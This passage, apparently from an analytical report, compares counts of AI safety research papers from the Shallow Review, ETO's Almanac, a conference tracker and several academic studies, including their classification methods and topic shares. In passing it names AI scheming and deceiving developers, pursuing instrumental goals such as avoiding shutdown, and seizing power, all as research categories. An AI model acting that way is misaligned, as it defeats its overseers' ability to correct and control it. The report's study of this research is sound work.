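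Without the repeats, red-teaming and sparse coding are still the two largest agendas, but capability evaluations, with 32 different titles, falls to fourth place behind reverse engineering, an interpretability agenda with 33. The order of the two largest headings also depends on how borderline outputs are classified. Black-box safety leads white-box safety by only 20 listings. The Shallow Review files all 18 outputs on unlearning under black-box safety, though it describes 8 of them as "mostly white-box". The same heading has 4 outputs on steering, which can involve changing a model's internal representations while it runs. Moving those 12 outputs would put white-box safety ahead by 214 to 210. Other borderline cases could move in the opposite direction, since the white-box agenda on lie detectors includes some that never look inside the model.

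The choice of headings matters even more. Most evaluations only observe a model's behaviour, so they could reasonably have gone under black-box safety, which would then have 405 listings, more than half the total. The 2025 Shallow Review gives evaluations a separate heading because the topic had become "so massive". This was one of several changes from 2024, when the main division was between controlling models and understanding them. Because of these changes, comparing the headings' totals between the two years would mostly measure the reorganisation.

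The overall totals are also hard to compare. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research explains the latest jump by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown". The writers also estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the other 440 links came from looking harder.

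### Work that is easy to publish

The 2025 Shallow Review tries to include early-stage ideas, but admits to capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. A researcher who has spent the year working out the right question may have nothing to list, while someone testing a new jailbreak can finish several papers in that time.

This probably inflates the totals for red-teaming and sparse coding relative to theory. Both have established methods and plenty of models to try them on. The effect is hard to measure because the writers could not find the unpublished work that would correct the totals.

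The 2025 Shallow Review used only public information and largely excluded private documents and chat groups, so unpublished work inside companies is another gap. A list can also understate the work that companies do publish. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety research into system cards, reports of about 60 pages that accompany its models, and a reader who counts only papers would miss most of that.

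The 2025 Shallow Review partly makes up for this with two lists at the end. One names organisations that were active but had published no technical safety work that the team knew of, such as Conjecture and Workshop Labs, and the other, called the "Graveyard", names agendas that are known to have been abandoned. Neither list adds to the totals, but a newcomer choosing a research topic might learn more from an abandoned agenda than from another ten papers in a popular one. The review also warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that either is unimportant.

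### Updates since publication

The 2025 edition came out in December 2025, and the writers continued to correct it and add to it afterwards without always updating the printed counts. The forum post has five titles under "hyperstition studies", which concerns how stories about AI affect the models trained on them, but the count in the heading is still four. The lists for character training and for teaching models to explain their own workings are also each one title longer than the counts in their headings. The total of 772 uses the printed counts, so these missing titles make it slightly too low, though the repeated titles affect it more.

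As of 5 December 2026, there seems to be no 2026 edition or continuously updated version. This is only weak evidence that the series has ended, since the previous edition also came out in December. But the writers doubt that they can keep making the review this way. They expect the field to eventually become too large for people to list by hand in this much detail, even with help from language models.

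## How much AI research do automated counts call safety research?

In four automated counts, safety's share of AI research ranges from about 2% to about 12%. Three cover leading AI conferences and give shares of 6.1%, 6.4% and about 12% for 2025. The fourth, ETO's Research Almanac, covers a far larger literature and gives an estimate of about 2% for 2018 to 2023.

Software can scan far more titles and abstracts than the hand-compiled Shallow Review could list, but people still have to define what counts as safety research. The four teams used different definitions and different sets of papers, which explains most of the spread in their results.

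### The Research Almanac

The Almanac draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database of more than 280 million scholarly articles in every subject. ETO's *Documentation* explains that staff combine records from five sources, including arXiv and Semantic Scholar, and remove duplicates. An article counts as AI safety research only if one classifier labels it as about AI, a second labels it as about safety, and it has an English title or abstract.

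ETO deliberately defined safety broadly, to cover most of what a reasonable person might mean by the term. Its rules of thumb include work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, testing, and the training of an AI system's users. They exclude most research on protecting private data, theoretical work on what fairness or ethics should mean, and the use of AI for other safety purposes, such as preventing crime.

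They also leave out research agendas and studies of safety research itself. They would probably exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Larks admired, because much of it is a research agenda. They would also exclude Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, which is a study of safety research.

To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO used weak supervision, a method in which people write many rough rules and a program learns from the rules' combined verdicts. It worked like this:

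1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not.
2. They added 15,000 unmarked articles about AI and divided the whole collection, keeping 15% for developing rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training.
3. They wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 look for words, phrases or dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar text.
4. Software combined the rules' verdicts into a provisional label for each article.
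5. Staff trained a simple statistical model on the provisional labels and ran it on the AI articles in the corpus.

One rule might vote for safety whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might vote against it when an abstract is about predicting crime. Neither rule is reliable alone, but on average about five rules applied to each article in the development set, so the others could outvote a mistaken one. The final model also learns which other words tend to appear in safety articles, so it can sometimes recognise a safety article that matches none of the original keywords. Still, about a quarter of the articles it flagged in testing were not about safety.

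ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and the next edition reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. That figure is loose, since ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the 2026 update, which moved the period to 2019 to 2024. 21% of safety articles (11,829) now have an author at an American organisation and 12% (6,772) have one at a Chinese organisation, though Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. The American share was 30% in the previous edition, but ETO has since improved its records of where authors work, so the fall may not be real.

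The refreshed safety page has no worldwide total, but if 11,829 articles are 21% of it, the total is about 56,000. ETO reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, which it says is roughly 10% of AI research, implying about 2 million AI articles. Safety would then be a little under 3% of AI research. Several of these figures are rounded, so the estimate is weak evidence that the share has risen since the previous edition.

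### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The Tracker covers a much smaller literature, papers accepted by three major machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It classifies 2,328 of its 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

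A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, receives each paper's title and abstract and chooses one of four classes:

- AI safety, which concerns the most advanced models and the danger of misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model assigns each paper to only one class, so a paper whose abstract is about both fairness and safety is left out of the safety count if the model classifies it as fairness. The model also scores how central safety is to each safety paper.

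| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences in 2025. ICLR and ICML alone accepted almost as many papers in 2026 as all three conferences did in 2025, and more of them were about safety. Adding NeurIPS will raise the number of safety papers considerably but will probably change their share much less, because that share has been similar at all three conferences.

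The Tracker's makers describe the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% as roughly 25-fold. That is correct, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model had identified 12 that year, the rise would have been about 19-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is much safer to quote because it doesn't depend on so few papers.

These counts are meant to measure how far safety has become part of ordinary machine-learning research, not to measure the whole safety field.

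### Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences

Silva and Oduro counted safety papers to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They found that 8 of 2,182 papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. To compare safety research with AI ethics research, they needed conferences where both appear.

Their 69,290 papers therefore come from four machine-learning conferences (the Tracker's three, plus the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conference), three conferences on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The machine-learning conferences supply 76.5% of the papers and the ethics conferences only 2.5%. The collection excludes workshops and separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

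Silva and Oduro think the usual definition of AI safety is too narrow, but they deliberately used a narrow one. They took it from research agendas in the field and from the published frameworks in which AI companies say which dangers would make them act. They wanted to measure how much work on racial harm falls outside safety as companies and researchers now define it, and a broader definition would have hidden that.

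The classification has two stages. In the first, a language model puts each paper into one of four classes, almost the same four as the Tracker's, and keeps doubtful cases. In the second, a newer version of the model receives a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of difficult cases. It then applies what Silva and Oduro call a motivation gate, a score for how much the paper is about safety:

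- **1:** safety is a side note.
- **2:** safety is one of two equal goals.
- **3:** safety is the main goal.

The second stage removes papers that score 1 from the count. For example, a paper might present a cheaper way to train language models and add that the method might also help with alignment. The first stage could keep this paper as a doubtful case, but the second should give it a 1 and remove it. The second stage removed 990 of the 3,172 candidates, or 31%. It cannot move a paper to another class. If the model disagrees with the first stage's classification, it records the disagreement and the original class stands.

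After the gate, Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share rose only about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety also overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025.

The gate makes a large difference to these figures. Silva and Oduro report that in every year, safety's share before the gate was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, which would make it about 8% in 2025. Adding 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025 changes the rise from 13-fold (0.5% to 6.4%) to fourfold (about 2% to about 8%). The 13-fold figure therefore depends on whether roughly a hundred borderline papers from 2020 should count. The rise in percentage points is about the same either way, and Silva and Oduro point out that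 the two series have the same shape.

### A search for keywords

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that safety research neglects two harms to users: losing skills because an AI does the work, and becoming addicted to chatbots. To show what researchers study instead, they searched papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%).

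Their search counts a paper as safety research if its title or abstract contains a matching term. Some terms are general, such as "harm", "risk", "red teaming" and "jailbreak", and others come from particular topics, including toxic language, fairness, child abuse, cybersecurity and factual accuracy. The search doesn't sort papers into classes or test their main purpose, so it can count a paper that a classifier would have labelled as ethics.

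A word search can also miscount papers when a word has several meanings. In machine learning, "risk" often means a model's expected error, and a paper on reducing that error may have nothing to do with danger. Chalkidis and Søgaard replaced some general terms with more specific ones to reduce such errors, for instance searching for "child abuse" instead of "child". They had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they say they care more about the general trend than the exact numbers. Their 12% is therefore the least precise of the three conference figures for 2025.

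### What would each count include?

The table applies the published rules to six imaginary papers. "Ten conferences" refers to Silva and Oduro's count and "keywords" to Chalkidis and Søgaard's.

| Subject of the paper | Almanac | Tracker | Ten conferences | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making an image classifier resist altered pictures | Yes | Unclear | No (reliability) | If the abstract mentions adversarial attacks |
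| Racial stereotypes in a chatbot's answers | Yes | Probably not (ethics) | Usually not (ethics) | If it mentions fairness |
| Reducing a chatbot's false statements, or hallucinations | Probably | No (truthfulness) | No (reliability) | If it uses a word such as "factual" |
| How a small neural network represents a concept | Probably | Probably | Yes | Only if it happens to use a listed word |
| Training a model on medical records without exposing them | Usually not | Probably not | No (ethics) | Only if it happens to use a listed word |

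As an exception, Silva and Oduro would count a paper on stereotypes as safety research if it treated them mainly as a problem for the safety of advanced models, for example by testing a chatbot's safeguards against them. They would also count a paper on extracting private data from a language model, even though they class protecting privacy during training as ethics. They classify robustness to malicious inputs by the type of system, as reliability for an image classifier and as safety for a language model.

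The Tracker's treatment of research on image classifiers is less clear. Its largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, whereas Silva and Oduro found mostly interpretability papers in those years. The Tracker therefore probably includes some robustness papers that they would have classed as reliability.

The definitions overlap only partly. The keyword search includes work on fairness that both classifiers usually leave out, but it can miss interpretability papers that both include. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of their safety abstracts describe no harm. For example, an abstract about how a network does addition may not contain the words "risk" or "harm", so a search for those words would miss the paper.

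Silva and Oduro compared their labels with the broader ones of Roytburg and Miller, who included robustness, uncertainty and verification in safety. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro classified 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Many of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense. In reinforcement learning, for instance, "conservative" can mean that a program avoids relying on actions for which it has little data.

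### Why are the 2025 figures 6.1%, 6.4% and about 12%?

The Tracker's 6.1% and Silva and Oduro's 6.4% are close, but they are not independent. The Tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, and the two teams have the same number of papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. They also used models from the same DeepSeek family and nearly identical sets of classes. Similar models given similar instructions should give similar answers about largely the same papers. The agreement therefore shows that the method is fairly repeatable, but it is much weaker evidence that the definition is good.

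The remaining 0.3 points could come from the additional conferences, the motivation gate or small differences in the instructions. The ethics conferences don't explain the difference, because Silva and Oduro's figure for 2025 is still 6.4% without them. Excluding them has little effect because they are small and a similar share of the papers at these conferences that year (27 of 459) was about safety.

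The gap between 6.4% and 12% comes mostly from different definitions, since the conferences overlap heavily here too. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers made up another 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. Adding them to the safety papers gives 10.6%, close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%.

That sum is only a rough reconstruction. Silva and Oduro's ethics class includes a lot of privacy research, which the keyword list does not cover as a topic. The keyword search also picks up work on factual accuracy, which Silva and Oduro put under reliability. The two totals could therefore be similar and still contain many different papers. But the sum suggests that most of the difference would disappear if the two teams agreed on whether fairness and toxic language are part of safety.

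The figures around 6% are therefore the better estimate of how much research concerns misaligned or dangerous advanced AI. The 12% figure is closer to the share of papers about any harm from AI, so it would be misleading as evidence that many researchers are working on loss of control.

### Why can't the Almanac's 2% go beside them?

The Almanac has one of the broadest definitions of safety research, yet it reports the lowest share. A reader might conclude that safety research is three times as common at leading conferences as in AI research generally.

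The period explains much of this, because the Almanac's 2% covers 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences. The Tracker's rows for 2019 to 2023 add up to 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%. Silva and Oduro's papers for 2020 to 2023 also give 0.9%. The Almanac's share is therefore about twice as high as the other two over roughly the same years, as one would expect from a broader definition.

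The refreshed Almanac allows a closer comparison because it covers 2019 to 2024, the same period as six of the Tracker's rows. In those rows, 585 of 31,566 papers (1.9%) are safety papers, while the estimate for the Almanac was a little under 3%. The Almanac's share is still higher, but the gap is smaller than in the earlier comparison.

Even for the same years, the percentages are not comparable, because their denominators contain different kinds of research. The Almanac divides its count of safety articles by all the English-language work that its classifier labels as AI, in any journal, conference or preprint collection it covers. That total includes work such as a hospital's study of software for finding tumours, which would rarely appear at NeurIPS. Such studies lower safety's share if few of them are about safety. But the Almanac also defines safety broadly enough to count some applied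 work, such as testing a medical system under real conditions, which raises the share. The published figures do not show how large either effect is.

The absolute numbers differ even more. The Almanac has roughly 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024, almost 100 times as many as the Tracker. Both figures need explanation if they are used as counts of "AI safety papers". The Tracker's is too low because it covers only three conferences, and the Almanac's includes thousands of articles by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

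### How fast has the research grown?

Every count shows growth. The number of safety articles in the Almanac roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, rising by 312%. The conference counts rose faster, with the sharpest increase between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in the Tracker and from 1.5% to 4.0% in Silva and Oduro's data. The share continued to rise afterwards, but somewhat more slowly.

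ETO found an especially large jump one year earlier, in 2023. The two findings may partly reflect the same increase. ETO dates an article that appears more than once by its earliest version, so a preprint from autumn 2023 that a conference published in 2024 counts towards 2023 in the Almanac and 2024 in the conference data. The Almanac's edition also stopped at 2023, so it could not have shown a larger jump the following year. Chalkidis and Søgaard give overall shares in their text only for 2022 and 2025, so readers can't tell from those figures when the increase happened.

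The counts differ much more in the size of the increase. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share rose sixfold in the Tracker, from 1.0% to 6.1%, but only by about a third in the keyword search, from 9% to 12%. The keyword search's share was nine times the Tracker's in 2022 and about twice the Tracker's in 2025.

One likely reason is that many researchers changed the systems they studied. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the share of papers on generative AI rose from about 15% in 2022 to about half in 2025. For example, a research group might have worked on defending image classifiers against malicious inputs in 2020 and on defending chatbots in 2025. The keyword search could count its papers in both years. Silva and Oduro's rules would class the earlier papers as reliability research and the later ones as safety research, so the group would add to the growth of safety research even though its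 basic question hadn't changed.

This cannot account for all of the growth. The keyword share also rose, at conferences that more than doubled in size from 2022 to 2025, and some of the newer topics hardly existed before there were capable language models to study. But the sixfold rise does not mean that six times as many researchers, relative to the field, decided to work on safety, because some were already doing similar work on systems that the definition did not cover.

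## Which problems and catastrophe scenarios attract the most papers?

Interpretability has the most papers in both conference counts that sort safety research by topic, the Tracker's and Silva and Oduro's. Alignment training, red-teaming and adversarial robustness account for most of the rest. Very few papers in either count are mainly about a particular catastrophe scenario, such as an AI system deceiving its developers or helping someone make a biological weapon.

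### The largest topics

Both counts place each safety paper in a single subdomain. Silva and Oduro use the Tracker's 17 subdomains and add two, one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and one for audits. In the table, "ten conferences" refers to their count.

| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
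| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
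| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 21 | 1.0% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | | 91 | 4.2% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | | 13 | 0.6% |
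| Total | 2,328 | | 2,182 | |

Safeguards are protections that developers add to a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and pursue goals. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems could themselves be harmed.

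Interpretability, red-teaming, alignment training and adversarial robustness are the Tracker's four largest subdomains and make up 73% of its safety papers. The same four topics make up 78% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Without adversarial robustness, the share is 60% in the Tracker and 72% in Silva and Oduro's count, where the other three topics are the largest.

The counts differ most on attacks on models. The Tracker has about as many papers on adversarial robustness as on red-teaming, while Silva and Oduro have more than three times as many on red-teaming. Together, the two topics make up 25% of the papers in both counts (584 and 549). The split probably differs partly because Silva and Oduro's rules exclude most work on defending image classifiers, which would otherwise go under adversarial robustness. The boundary between the topics is also hard to draw, since a paper may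 present both a new jailbreak and a way to train a model to resist it. The combined share is therefore more reliable than the figure for either topic.

Interpretability's lead also depends on Silva and Oduro's rule that even work on toy models counts as safety research if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason. Some of these papers may be far from any use in preventing harm.

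### Papers about particular catastrophes

Silva and Oduro single out four subdomains as work on catastrophic risk: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk. Together these contain 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total. Silva and Oduro find this surprising because fear of catastrophe is so prominent in the public case for AI safety.

The Tracker has 101 papers in the same four subdomains, or 4.3%. That share is still small, but more than three times as large. Most of the difference comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, where the Tracker has 44 more papers, and scheming, where it has 20 more.

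The choice of conferences can't explain why the Tracker's count of these papers is higher. Silva and Oduro covered all three of the Tracker's conferences and seven others, so they should have found at least as many of these papers in the years both counts cover. The additional conferences could lower the percentage if researchers there rarely write about catastrophes, but not the number.

The extra year explains more of the difference. The Tracker includes 999 safety papers from 2026, or 43% of its total. If the four subdomains had been equally common in every year, leaving out 2026 would reduce the 101 papers to about 58, which is still twice as many as 28. But the Tracker reports that scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost nothing, so the subdomains were not equally common in every year.

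Papers from 2026 could account for the whole gap in such a young area, but it seems more likely that the two classifiers also labelled similar papers differently. If the four subdomains made up 1.3% of the Tracker's safety papers before 2026, as in the other count, that would be about 17 of 1,329 papers. The other 84 would have to come from 2026, when they would make up 8.4% of safety papers. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share for 2025 was at most 2.2%, which assumes that all 28 papers came from that year. The share would have to rise almost fourfold in one year.

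That could happen in several ways. The two additional subdomains in Silva and Oduro's scheme contain 104 papers, and the Tracker's classifier might have put some of these under dangerous-capability evaluations. For example, a paper that tests whether chatbots will explain how to make a nerve agent could reasonably go under dangerous capabilities, red-teaming or harm evaluations. Silva and Oduro's second stage also removed nearly a third of the candidate papers, some of which may have covered catastrophic risk as a secondary subject.

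Both counts probably understate this kind of testing. Silva and Oduro's collection excludes the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well submit new tests of dangerous capabilities, and the Tracker's apparently does too.

Multi-agent safety shows a similar gap, with 45 papers in the Tracker and 19 in the other count. Those 45 papers are only 1.9% of the Tracker's total, while multi-agent work makes up 8% of the listings in the 2025 Shallow Review, which also includes preprints and forum posts.

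The four subdomains correspond only loosely to scenarios. Scheming and control both concern a system that works against its developers, and together they have 43 papers in the Tracker and 16 in Silva and Oduro's count. Biorisk, which mostly concerns misuse, has 3 papers in the Tracker and 1 in Silva and Oduro's count. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong to both scenarios, because researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon and whether it could act without human help.

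Neither scheme has a subdomain for gradual disempowerment, in which people gradually lose control of their institutions. A paper on that subject could be classified under policy, strategy or multi-agent safety, or outside safety altogether. These tables therefore give no figure for it, which doesn't mean that there are no papers on it.

The 1.3% figure also depends on which subdomains count as work on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro did not include scalable oversight, monitoring, model organisms, multi-agent safety or agent foundations, although people often work on these because they worry about powerful systems that nobody can supervise. Adding all five raises the share to 10% in their count (218 papers) and 17% in the Tracker (395). Those figures are probably too high, since scalable oversight can include work with everyday purposes, such as having one model check another's answers to maths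 problems. But the range is wide enough that a figure for "catastrophic risk research" is hard to interpret without knowing which topics it includes.

### Changes since 2020

Silva and Oduro found that the mix of topics changed as the field grew. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking, testing or constraining them. Multiplying a topic's published share by the total number of safety papers that year gives the approximate number of papers on that topic.

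| Group of subdomains | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Agent foundations had about as many conference papers in 2025 as in 2020, although Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". Its share of papers fell sharply because the rest of the field grew. Interpretability also lost share, even though the number of interpretability papers rose more than twentyfold.

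The starting percentages are sensitive to small changes because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. If three fewer papers that year had been about agent foundations, its share would have started below 10%. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable for this reason. The 2025 shares are much more stable because they are based on 1,282 papers.

The second group grew because companies released chatbots to the public, and researchers could then attack them, train them to refuse harmful requests and build filters for them. Silva and Oduro attribute the change to this move towards language models. Alignment training makes up a third of the group over the six years, so the group's current 60% share of safety research is not all about attacks and defences in the narrow sense.

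The Tracker seems to show the opposite trend, with interpretability overtaking adversarial robustness as the largest topic in 2023. But it has only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so how a few dozen papers on image classifiers are counted could decide which topic comes first in those years. The two counts agree that, more recently, work on language models grew quickly and newer topics such as scheming began to appear.

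### Sorting papers by type of risk

Some mappings sort papers by what could go wrong instead of by subdomain, and these have quite different topics at the top.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), is a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched two large databases for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They completed the search on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, plus 117 more by starting from 11 influential works and following citations. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383 that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation and offered something useful beyond one particular application.

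They sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on an earlier scheme from DeepMind.

| Type of risk | Example | Papers | Share of the 383 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels in the training data make a classifier unreliable | 110 | 29% |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions | 72 | 19% |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do | 66 | 17% |
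| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals conflict with what people want | 57 | 15% |
| Unsafe exploration | A system tries a dangerous action while learning | 54 | 14% |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input to fool the model | 49 | 13% |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training | 47 | 12% |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward signal | 20 | 5% |

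The counts add up to 475, more than the number of papers, because some papers address more than one risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh calculate percentages from that total, so they report 23% for noise and outliers, although 29% of the papers address that risk.

Papers directly about existential risk are probably no more than 5% of the total, because they belong to the smallest category, which also includes theoretical work on systems that modify themselves or resist correction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes the share of papers that dealt explicitly with extinction as very small.

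Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction is misleading. They see most of the research as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where people also try to make systems reliable and predictable. They worry that engineers who doubt the extinction scenarios will feel excluded from AI safety, and that politicians who share those doubts will resist useful safety measures. They still regard existential risk as a proper subject for research.

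The review shows that people have written many papers about making AI safe without any catastrophe in mind. It is weaker evidence about which risks attract the most papers. In statistics, a method is "robust" if a few unusual data points don't change its results much. A search for "robust" together with "machine learning" will therefore find a lot of work on noise and outliers, whether or not the researchers consider themselves part of AI safety. The review required papers to mention safety as a motivation, which would remove some of this work, but the search terms still favoured it.

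The cut-off date also matters because the review covers the literature before most of its recent growth. Only about 9% of the safety papers in the Tracker date from 2023 or earlier. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, was the main method in 21 of the review's 383 papers (5%). Interpretability of all kinds accounts for 28% of papers in the Tracker and 35% in Silva and Oduro's count.

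*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a follow-up study, shows how much the choice of papers affected the ranking. The researchers kept the original 383 papers and added 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and other sources, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. The new collection ran to July 2025. One of the researchers read each title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three specific risks from a list of 56, which they had grouped into broader types.

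System misspecification is now the most common type of problem, and noise and outliers appear much later in the discussion of the results. Misspecification here includes poor modelling choices, overfitting to particular data, and tests that don't measure what they should. This change is poor evidence of a trend, because nearly four-fifths of the papers are new to the collection and come from a different kind of source. The researchers also revised the categories between the two studies, and a broad category for design and measurement problems will tend to rank near the top.

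Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh introduced a category for "domain-specific risks", which they mention last. It covers cyberattacks, weapons development and political destabilisation, but also the ordinary dangers of putting AI into robots and cars.

Catastrophe scenarios also appear in other categories. The most frequent specific risks under "lack of monitoring" include instrumental goals and accumulative systemic risks, which a reader could easily miss by looking only at the broad types. An instrumental goal, such as getting money or avoiding shutdown, is one a system pursues because it helps with almost any other aim. Such goals are central to the scenario in which a misaligned system seizes power. Accumulative risks build up gradually across society, much as in gradual disempowerment.

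### Misinformation, discrimination and users' minds

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched conference papers for five areas of harm to people and society. Throughout 2022 to 2025, the two areas with the most papers were information hazards (their term for false or misleading content) and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use (including cyberattacks, child abuse material and weapons of mass destruction) came third and violent, sexual or illegal content came fourth, both with far fewer papers.

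Cognitive and mental health had the fewest papers, 10 out of about 18,000 in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction at these conferences and none on deskilling, where people lose abilities because they let an AI do the work.

Misalignment is missing from this ranking because the study did not search for it as an area. The study took its areas from existing lists of AI risks, one of which includes loss of control, but focused on harms that companies already recognise and compared these with neglected ones. We therefore can't conclude from the lead of information hazards that researchers pay more attention to misinformation than to scheming. That lead also reflects the study's broad definition of safety, which includes factual accuracy.

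Discrimination's second-place ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because the published keywords for fairness include "representation", which in machine learning usually means the way a model encodes its data. The narrower terms used for conference papers should have removed many false matches, but perhaps not all.

The near-absence of work on deskilling is harder to explain away, because the gap between 10 papers and thousands is so large. Researchers in medicine and human–computer interaction do study the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a medical journal study that found doctors became worse at colonoscopies after getting used to AI assistance, and a survey of more than 300 office workers about AI and critical thinking. But technical work on designing AI systems that avoid this harm seems scarce.

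They found much the same pattern in company documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, and cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations for these priorities, though they admit that these rest largely on their own impressions. Companies have to obey laws on discrimination and illegal content, and they lose customers if their products seem unreliable or offensive. Toxic language is easy to recognise in a single answer, whereas addiction develops over many conversations. Academics need to publish, so they prefer problems with existing datasets and a good chance of progress. They also tend to follow the industry's lead because companies have most of the money and computing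 power.

The point about easy measurement resembles Arb Research's remark about legible problems. It has some support in Silva and Oduro's data, where 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Jailbreaks can be scored by their success rate, but no comparable score exists for whether a company would notice its AI system secretly working against it. This may be one reason there are so few papers on control.

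### How often do safety papers mention harm to people?

Silva and Oduro recorded whether each abstract mentions any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence. Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, 246 (11%) do, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

The share of abstracts that mention harm to people is 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training, 22% for red-teaming and 46% for auditing. Interpretability is the largest subdomain, so it pulls the overall figure down.

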